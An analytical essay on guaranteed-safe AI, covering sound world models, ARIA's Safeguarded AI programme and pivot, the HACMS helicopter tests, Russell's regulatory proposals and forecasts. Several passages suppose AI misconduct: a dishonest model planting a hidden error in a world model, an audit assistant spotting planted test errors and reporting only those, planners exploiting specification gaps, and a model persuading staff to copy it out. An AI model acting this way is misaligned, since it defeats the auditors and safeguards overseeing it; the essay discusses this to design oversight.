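Dickson argued in his critique of guaranteed-safe AI that its proofs will only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example was Perseverance, the Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard program would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also thought that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its initial state, and that any guarantees would last for short periods at best.

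Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model. Her main reply is that the model can be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the real system might do and possibly things it can't do. If *R* is the set of things that can really happen and *M* is the set the model allows, the model is sound when *R* ⊆ *M*. If the verifier then shows that every outcome in *M* is safe, every outcome in *R* is safe too, even if nobody knows which one will occur. The battery's engineers already treat the leak as a range, and they can do the same with the initial charge by verifying the schedule for every starting value between 49 and 51 megawatt-hours.

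This reply answers the objection about initial data and also deals with the planner that looks for mistakes. If *R* is inside *M*, the verifier will pass no dangerous plan, however long the AI searches. But the proof assumes that *R* ⊆ *M*, which for a physical system is a claim about the world, so Dickson's objection returns in a narrower form. The AI may find any place within its reach where the claim fails.

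Engineers can make the claim safer by enlarging *M*. But if *M* is large enough, the verifier rejects everything, as it did with the drug pump, and then Hatfield-Dodds is right that a sound model isn't informative. How often this happens depends on what engineers can measure. Ammann recommends the approach for domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, which concedes much of Hatfield-Dodds's point.

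Her own examples are uneven. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She admits that the simulation has no certified limit on its error. The example shows that a simple model can be good enough to win games, where a misjudged bounce loses only a point, but it doesn't show that a simple model can be sound.

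The example of screening synthetic DNA fits her argument better. Dickson had argued that predicting how harmful a virus will be would require simulating the whole body. Ammann would ask only whether the virus could enter human cells, and refuse to make it unless it certainly could not. Overapproximations usually rule out some acceptable cases, and this one would block some useful gene therapies. Other kinds of dangerous sequences would need their own rules.

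Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. In a guaranteed-safe system, people can at least read and dispute these beliefs, provided the world model is not a black box. This is a real advantage, but reading exposes wrong values more easily than omissions. An expert will probably notice a leak of 0.05 that should be 0.5. If the model omits something, as the first tunnel program omitted storms, the expert has no wrong entry to notice.

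Ammann replies that operators can verify a system for a limited time and shut it down or switch to a backup unless it passes again. Short certificates don't lower the total risk by themselves. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each hour, then 10,000 one-hour certificates in a row have the same 37% chance of all holding as one long certificate. They help because fresh measurements keep small errors from adding up and a runtime monitor may catch a failed model in time, but neither helps when the accident is the first sign of the failure.

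### Why it matters whether the AI is honest

Ammann's thesis for ARIA assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without being trusted blindly. But Ammann acknowledges that how much leverage people can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as models become more capable, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

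An auditor has to read much more of an AI's work if the AI may be dishonest than if it is only careless. Suppose a frontier model drafts a world model of a power grid with 10,000 equations. If the AI is honest but careless and gets 1% of them wrong at random, an expert who reads 300 equations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can then send the whole draft back. If the AI is dishonest and has planted a single harmful error, an expert who reads 300 equations has only a 3% chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, the expert has to read all 10,000 equations, 33 times as many, and recognise the error when they see it.

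AI assistants can help audit the draft, but then their honesty matters too. An assistant's report that it found no counterexamples is evidence that the specification is good only if the assistant actually searched for them. Auditors could test this by planting a few errors and seeing whether the assistant reports them, but a capable assistant might recognise the planted errors and report only those.

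Honesty matters much less for proofs, where a dishonest AI mostly wastes computing time unless it finds a soundness bug.

### What the rebuilding route has to trust

Systems made of understood components also depend on world models, and people make mistakes in those models even when no AI is involved. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, even though the builders knew what every beam was for. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, once a deeper theory of engineering also explained how bridges fail.

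The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ and the problem with planners apply to these systems too. A well-founded battery controller that searches for the most profitable schedule will rank the 100 bad schedules highest if its equations understate the leak. The problem may even be worse here, because the controller normally uses the same equations to choose a schedule and to judge whether it is safe. Its engineers can add a separate checker with a more cautious model, which borrows from the checking route.

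The rebuilding route can remove the worry that the AI intends harm. A frontier model learned from a vast body of text and may contain information about batteries that the engineers left out of their equations. If it had a reason to damage the battery, it could use a weakness that the verifier doesn't check for. The rebuilt controller can also hit on that weakness, but only because a bad schedule happens to look profitable. Its only information about batteries is in the engineers' equations, and its only goal is the one they wrote down, so they can work out in advance which kinds of mistakes it will tend to make.

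This advantage shrinks as engineers add learned parts, and how much depends on where they put them. If a neural network forecasts electricity prices and the limits on charge don't depend on the forecast, a bad forecast costs money but can't make the battery unsafe. If a network predicts the leak, the proof of safety depends on the network, so the engineers need a bound on its error that holds in every case. The probabilities that NET-VISA learns are easier to check, because a seismologist can compare each one with a station's records.

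Engineers on the rebuilding route will probably also ask frontier models to write components, because that may be their only way to keep up. They would then face the same auditing problem as ARIA, since an untrusted model would have written the components. A probabilistic program from a frontier model is easier to read than a neural network, but one false number among 10,000 is just as hard to find as one false equation.

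The engineers do have more time to check a component than a plan. A plan for tomorrow's trading has to pass its check tonight, but they can audit a component before installing it and then use it for years, so a six-month audit may be practical. They can also have several people write the same component independently and compare the results, or ask a frontier model only for components that a proof can cover, such as the search procedure, and write the equations for the battery themselves. Each of these precautions uses some of the time the frontier model saved.

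## Which route would developers, industries and governments adopt?

The checking route is easier to adopt because a company that already sells a frontier model can add a checker to it, whereas rebuilding would mean replacing the product. The savings that Dalrymple and colleagues expect from reusing specifications and verifiers could make checking easier still to adopt, because developers are tempted to skimp on a safety measure they have to pay for again with every new model.

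### When reuse pays

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that thorough testing costs 12 units for each new model, while a checking system costs 100 units to build and 2 more for each model. After *n* models, testing has cost 12*n* and checking has cost 100 + 2*n*, so the totals are equal when *n* is 10.

| Models so far | Cost of testing each one | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 102 |
| 5 | 60 | 110 |
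| 10 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 240 | 140 |

Companies can break even much sooner if they share the system. If five of them split the 100 units, each pays 20 and recovers it after two models. If a public agency pays the 100 and gives the system away, checking is cheaper from the first model.

The history of seL4, the verified operating-system core, shows that some of this work is reusable. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, divide the 20 person-years of proof work into 11 on the proof itself and 9 on better proof tools, which other projects could use. The same verified core later ran on both a quadcopter and a helicopter.

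A company can reuse only part of its investment when it changes domains. If 40 of the 100 units go to proof tools and 60 to the world model and specification, a company that moves from grid batteries to drug pumps keeps the tools but has to spend another 60. Since checking saves 10 units per model, the company needs six models in each domain to recover that 60. With five per domain, it loses another 10 units each time it moves. With eight, it breaks even after two domains and 16 models.

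A specification can also stop working within one domain, as the temperature rule for the battery's casing did once a planner found a way around it. If each new model plans better than the last, engineers may have to keep repairing the specification, which would raise the cost per model above 2.

The example also assumes that the developer would otherwise test thoroughly. A developer that spends only 1 unit on testing each model will never save money by spending 2 on checking. Whether checking saves money therefore depends partly on how much testing customers and governments require.

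In some industries, the alternative to a checked AI is no AI. When Dalrymple planned ARIA's programme in 2024, he looked for applications where poor reliability was already keeping AI out. If a grid operator won't let an unchecked model control the network, a checked system only has to beat the operator's present methods, even if it performs worse than the unchecked model. The same is true of a controller built from understood components.

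### How ARIA changed course

The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has been the main practical test of the checking route. Dalrymple designed it to answer three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification wouldn't be competitive, and that businesses would buy mainstream AI anyway. To answer the third, he wanted an organisation to put a system with a safety guarantee into everyday use.

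The system would include a "gatekeeper", an AI that predicts what another AI's actions would do and allows only actions within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would eventually agree to use superhuman AI only behind such safeguards. In his simplified game-theory model, they could have reason to agree if the restrictions made it safe to release AI's full potential in less than 15 years, and if restricted AI meanwhile provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

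Five per cent is enough only if everybody accepts the restrictions. A company that could earn £100 million a year from unrestricted AI might settle for £6 million if it feared a disaster and knew that its rivals were settling for the same. If its rivals were still earning £100 million, the company would have little reason to hold back. So the plan needed an agreement as well as a working gatekeeper.

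In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would have developed specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money to its tools for modelling and proof.

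ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. It had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through a general chatbot. According to ARIA's programme page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people have to use it, and anyone who has downloaded a model can run that model without a gatekeeper.

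When Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026, she considered a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society harder to damage, starting with cybersecurity. This goal doesn't require everybody to cooperate. For example, a water company can install verified software and be safer even if its attackers use unrestricted AI.

ARIA's call for proposals that month offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and proving a component, independent hackers attack it for a week, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The call describes adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users as the programme's "ultimate test of success".

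ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also kept the call open, with a further deadline on 31 October 2026 (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). Projects can run until the end of November 2027, so it is too early to say whether operators will adopt what they produce.

Even complete success would leave most of the cost of cyberattacks in place. According to the call, attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the total. The rest involves methods such as tricking employees or tampering with a supplier's products.

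Dalrymple bet that general models would learn to do much of the specialised work that the checking route requires, and recent proofs about mathematics and software suggest he was right. A business that wants checked AI may therefore avoid the large cost of training a special model first.

The evidence on demand is less encouraging. ARIA moved from energy networks to software, the kind of closed domain Hatfield-Dodds had complained about, because cybersecurity had become urgent. It gave no sign that the physical trials had failed. The objections about competitiveness and buyers therefore remain largely untested outside software. Some earlier projects have continued. For example, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and is building and testing systems with industrial partners.

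ARIA cancelled £18 million for a specialised machine-learning project after deciding that general models would overtake it before it had properly started. The rebuilding route faces a similar risk, and anyone funding a new kind of AI over ten years would have to ask every year whether general models had overtaken it. But ARIA's tools could help the rebuilding route, because engineers there also need readable models and ways to combine them. ARIA's theory grants include one to Sam Staton, who works on probabilistic programming.

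### A helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

ARIA cites High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) as its precedent. This programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to build vehicles whose software hackers couldn't exploit. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, used to run it.

Fisher and colleagues describe how it began. Professional hackers had six weeks to study a small commercial quadcopter, with full access to its source code. They learned to take control of it in flight and crash its operator's computer. Researchers then replaced most of the software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in a programming language they had designed to rule out memory errors. They proved three things about the whole aircraft:

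1. Its software never misuses memory.
2. It ignores any message that is malformed or doesn't come with the right credentials.
3. Any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually gets to the motor controller.

The hackers had another six weeks with the new version and couldn't break in.

The next test included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. seL4 divided the mission computer into sealed compartments. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground, and another ran ordinary, unverified Linux with a camera program. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. They could disrupt the camera, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or affect the flight. A safety pilot who flew the helicopter noticed no difference in how it handled.

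DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) adds that the hackers attacked again while two test pilots were in the air, and failed again. DARPA reported that nobody had broken into the system as of April 2025. The proofs were limited because the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and considered mainly remote attacks. Still, this is unusually strong evidence, because the attackers knew the design and already had some access inside the system.

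HACMS combined elements of both routes. The engineers rebuilt the critical software from parts they understood, writing code and proofs together. They left the camera program unchanged but isolated it so that it couldn't do harm. A company could isolate a frontier model in the same way, although this would not stop the model from giving a person bad advice.

The method spread much more slowly than its results would suggest. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the military would require proofs in its contracts, and that contractors would then learn to write them and use the skill for civilian products such as pacemakers. In 2025 DARPA acknowledged that, until recently, complexity had kept the defence industry from widely adopting formally verified software.

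DARPA had applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and the US Air Force planned to use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives were using related tools that generate secure code for reading files. But nearly ten years after the helicopter flew, DARPA was still paying to move its tools into the armed services.

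Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why organisations hesitate. One is a shortage of experts, with a 2006 study estimating that there were fewer than 5,000 in the world. Verified software also tends to be somewhat slower, because every shortcut that speeds up a program needs its own proof. seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between programs, compared with 206 for a similar unverified system. Finally, proofs delay the product, which matters in markets where being first is an advantage.

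Facebook's experience with a tool called INFER suggests that a checking tool is easier to adopt when it fits into the way programmers already work. INFER checks each change to the company's apps in less than ten minutes, and programmers can't submit the change until they have dealt with any problems it finds. However, it proves only that the code avoids a few common errors.

AI has now removed much of the need for experts, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries showed, but it does less to create demand for proofs. Fisher and colleagues expected that full proofs would probably always be too expensive for some industries, such as web entertainment, unless regulators, courts or insurers required them. They wrote this before AI could find long proofs, so "always" now looks too strong. But a company has no reason to buy even a cheap proof if its customers don't ask for one and it doesn't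 pay for the damage its bugs cause.

### Russell's rules and the rules in force

Russell argues that governments should decide which route is adopted. In his Senate testimony, he pointed out that makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations must show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it. If an AI company can't do that, he said, "so be it". He also told the senators that, according to food safety experts, there are far more regulations about sandwiches than about AI.

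The narrow claims that Russell wants developers to prove concern what he called red lines in his 2024 talk, meaning obviously unacceptable behaviour such as an AI copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Ideally, regulators would define each line clearly enough for a machine to detect violations. Russell would also consider requiring an off switch and a detector that nobody can remove. In his testimony, he wanted any system that crossed a line to be taken off the market immediately.

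These rules would not necessarily favour Russell's own route. A developer could put a frontier model in a sealed compartment like the one on the helicopter and prove that no program inside can copy files out. That would satisfy a narrow rule against self-copying without anyone having to understand the model. The proof wouldn't cover a model that persuades an employee to copy it. To rule that out as well, regulators would have to ask developers to predict what the model will say, and a system made of understood parts might do better there.

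Some people would ignore the law, so Russell would enforce the rules with his proof-checking hardware. At first, the hardware could accept a digital signature from an approved software maker instead of a proof. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments would have few manufacturers to regulate.

Russell admitted that the change would be a "huge lift". To speed it up, he suggested that software makers release new versions that run only on the new machines. Customers who wanted the software would buy the machines, giving other software makers a reason to follow. But if 5% of customers own the new machines, the first company to switch gives up 95% of its market until the others upgrade. I doubt many companies would volunteer, though a government could require the change or buy the first machines itself.

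The laws in force in late 2026 require much less. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Both laws put some of the burden on developers, as Russell wanted, but a developer can comply with either without proving anything about how its model will behave.

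These laws may weaken the financial case for checking. In the example with invented units, a developer saved money because checking replaced testing. If the law requires the tests anyway, a developer with a checker pays 12 units for testing and 2 for checking, and never recovers the original 100 units. A business that only buys access to the model is better off, because someone else pays to test it.

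Aviation has a better arrangement, because manufacturers can use formal proof in place of some of the tests for aircraft software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the required standard, DO-178C, allows this. If AI regulators did the same and a proof cut the cost of testing from 12 units to 6, a developer with a checker would pay 8 units per model and save 4. It would break even after 25 models, or after five models each if five companies shared the system.

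Aviation's standard is also harder for black boxes to meet. Engineers have to trace the code back to written requirements, which they can do for a controller made of equations but not for billions of trained weights, so the rebuilding route has an advantage in aircraft and similar industries. A frontier model might still be used there if the safety argument depended entirely on a conventional checker and backup controller.

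Liability for software is changing too. Fisher and colleagues observed that society had traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from a defective product without showing that the maker was negligent. The directive doesn't require formal proofs, but insurers may start to ask why a company didn't have one.

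### How much time there is

Forecasters disagree about how long any of this can take. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates for AI outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

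The two groups forecast different things, and the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical proofs. But the gap is too large for those differences to fully explain it.

If the AI Futures Project is right, the rebuilding route can't produce a general-purpose competitor in time. NET-VISA took nine years to reach routine use, and HACMS was planned to last four and a half. Even the checking system in the example wouldn't pay for itself before the middle of 2029, because a developer that releases four models a year needs two and a half years to reach the tenth. The sensible projects would then be small ones that engineers can add to existing systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest remote kill switches, verified sensors, and geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area. Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as one reason for ARIA's move towards software,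 where a team finds out sooner whether its work is useful.

An AI that could replace the best researchers could also help rebuild AI from understood parts, perhaps in months. People would still have to audit the result, and they would be relying on a very capable system they did not yet trust. They would be much better prepared if they already had good specifications and tools for reading what the system wrote.

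If the institute's panel is right, there are about 20 years left. Organisations that replace their computers every five years would do so four times before 2047, so proof-checking hardware could spread through routine replacement. Regulators could start with narrow red lines and add to them. A new kind of AI could take twice as long to develop as NET-VISA did and still be ready in time, but it would have to compete with the frontier models of the day.

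A company has to act on the forecast it finds more likely, because it will go out of business if it prepares for the wrong market, but a government can afford to prepare for both forecasts. A government that spent £59 million on the rebuilding route, as much as the UK is spending on Safeguarded AI, would waste that money if powerful AI arrived in 2027. If it spent nothing and powerful AI arrived in 2047, regulators might by then want systems that engineers can explain, but nobody would have learned to build them.
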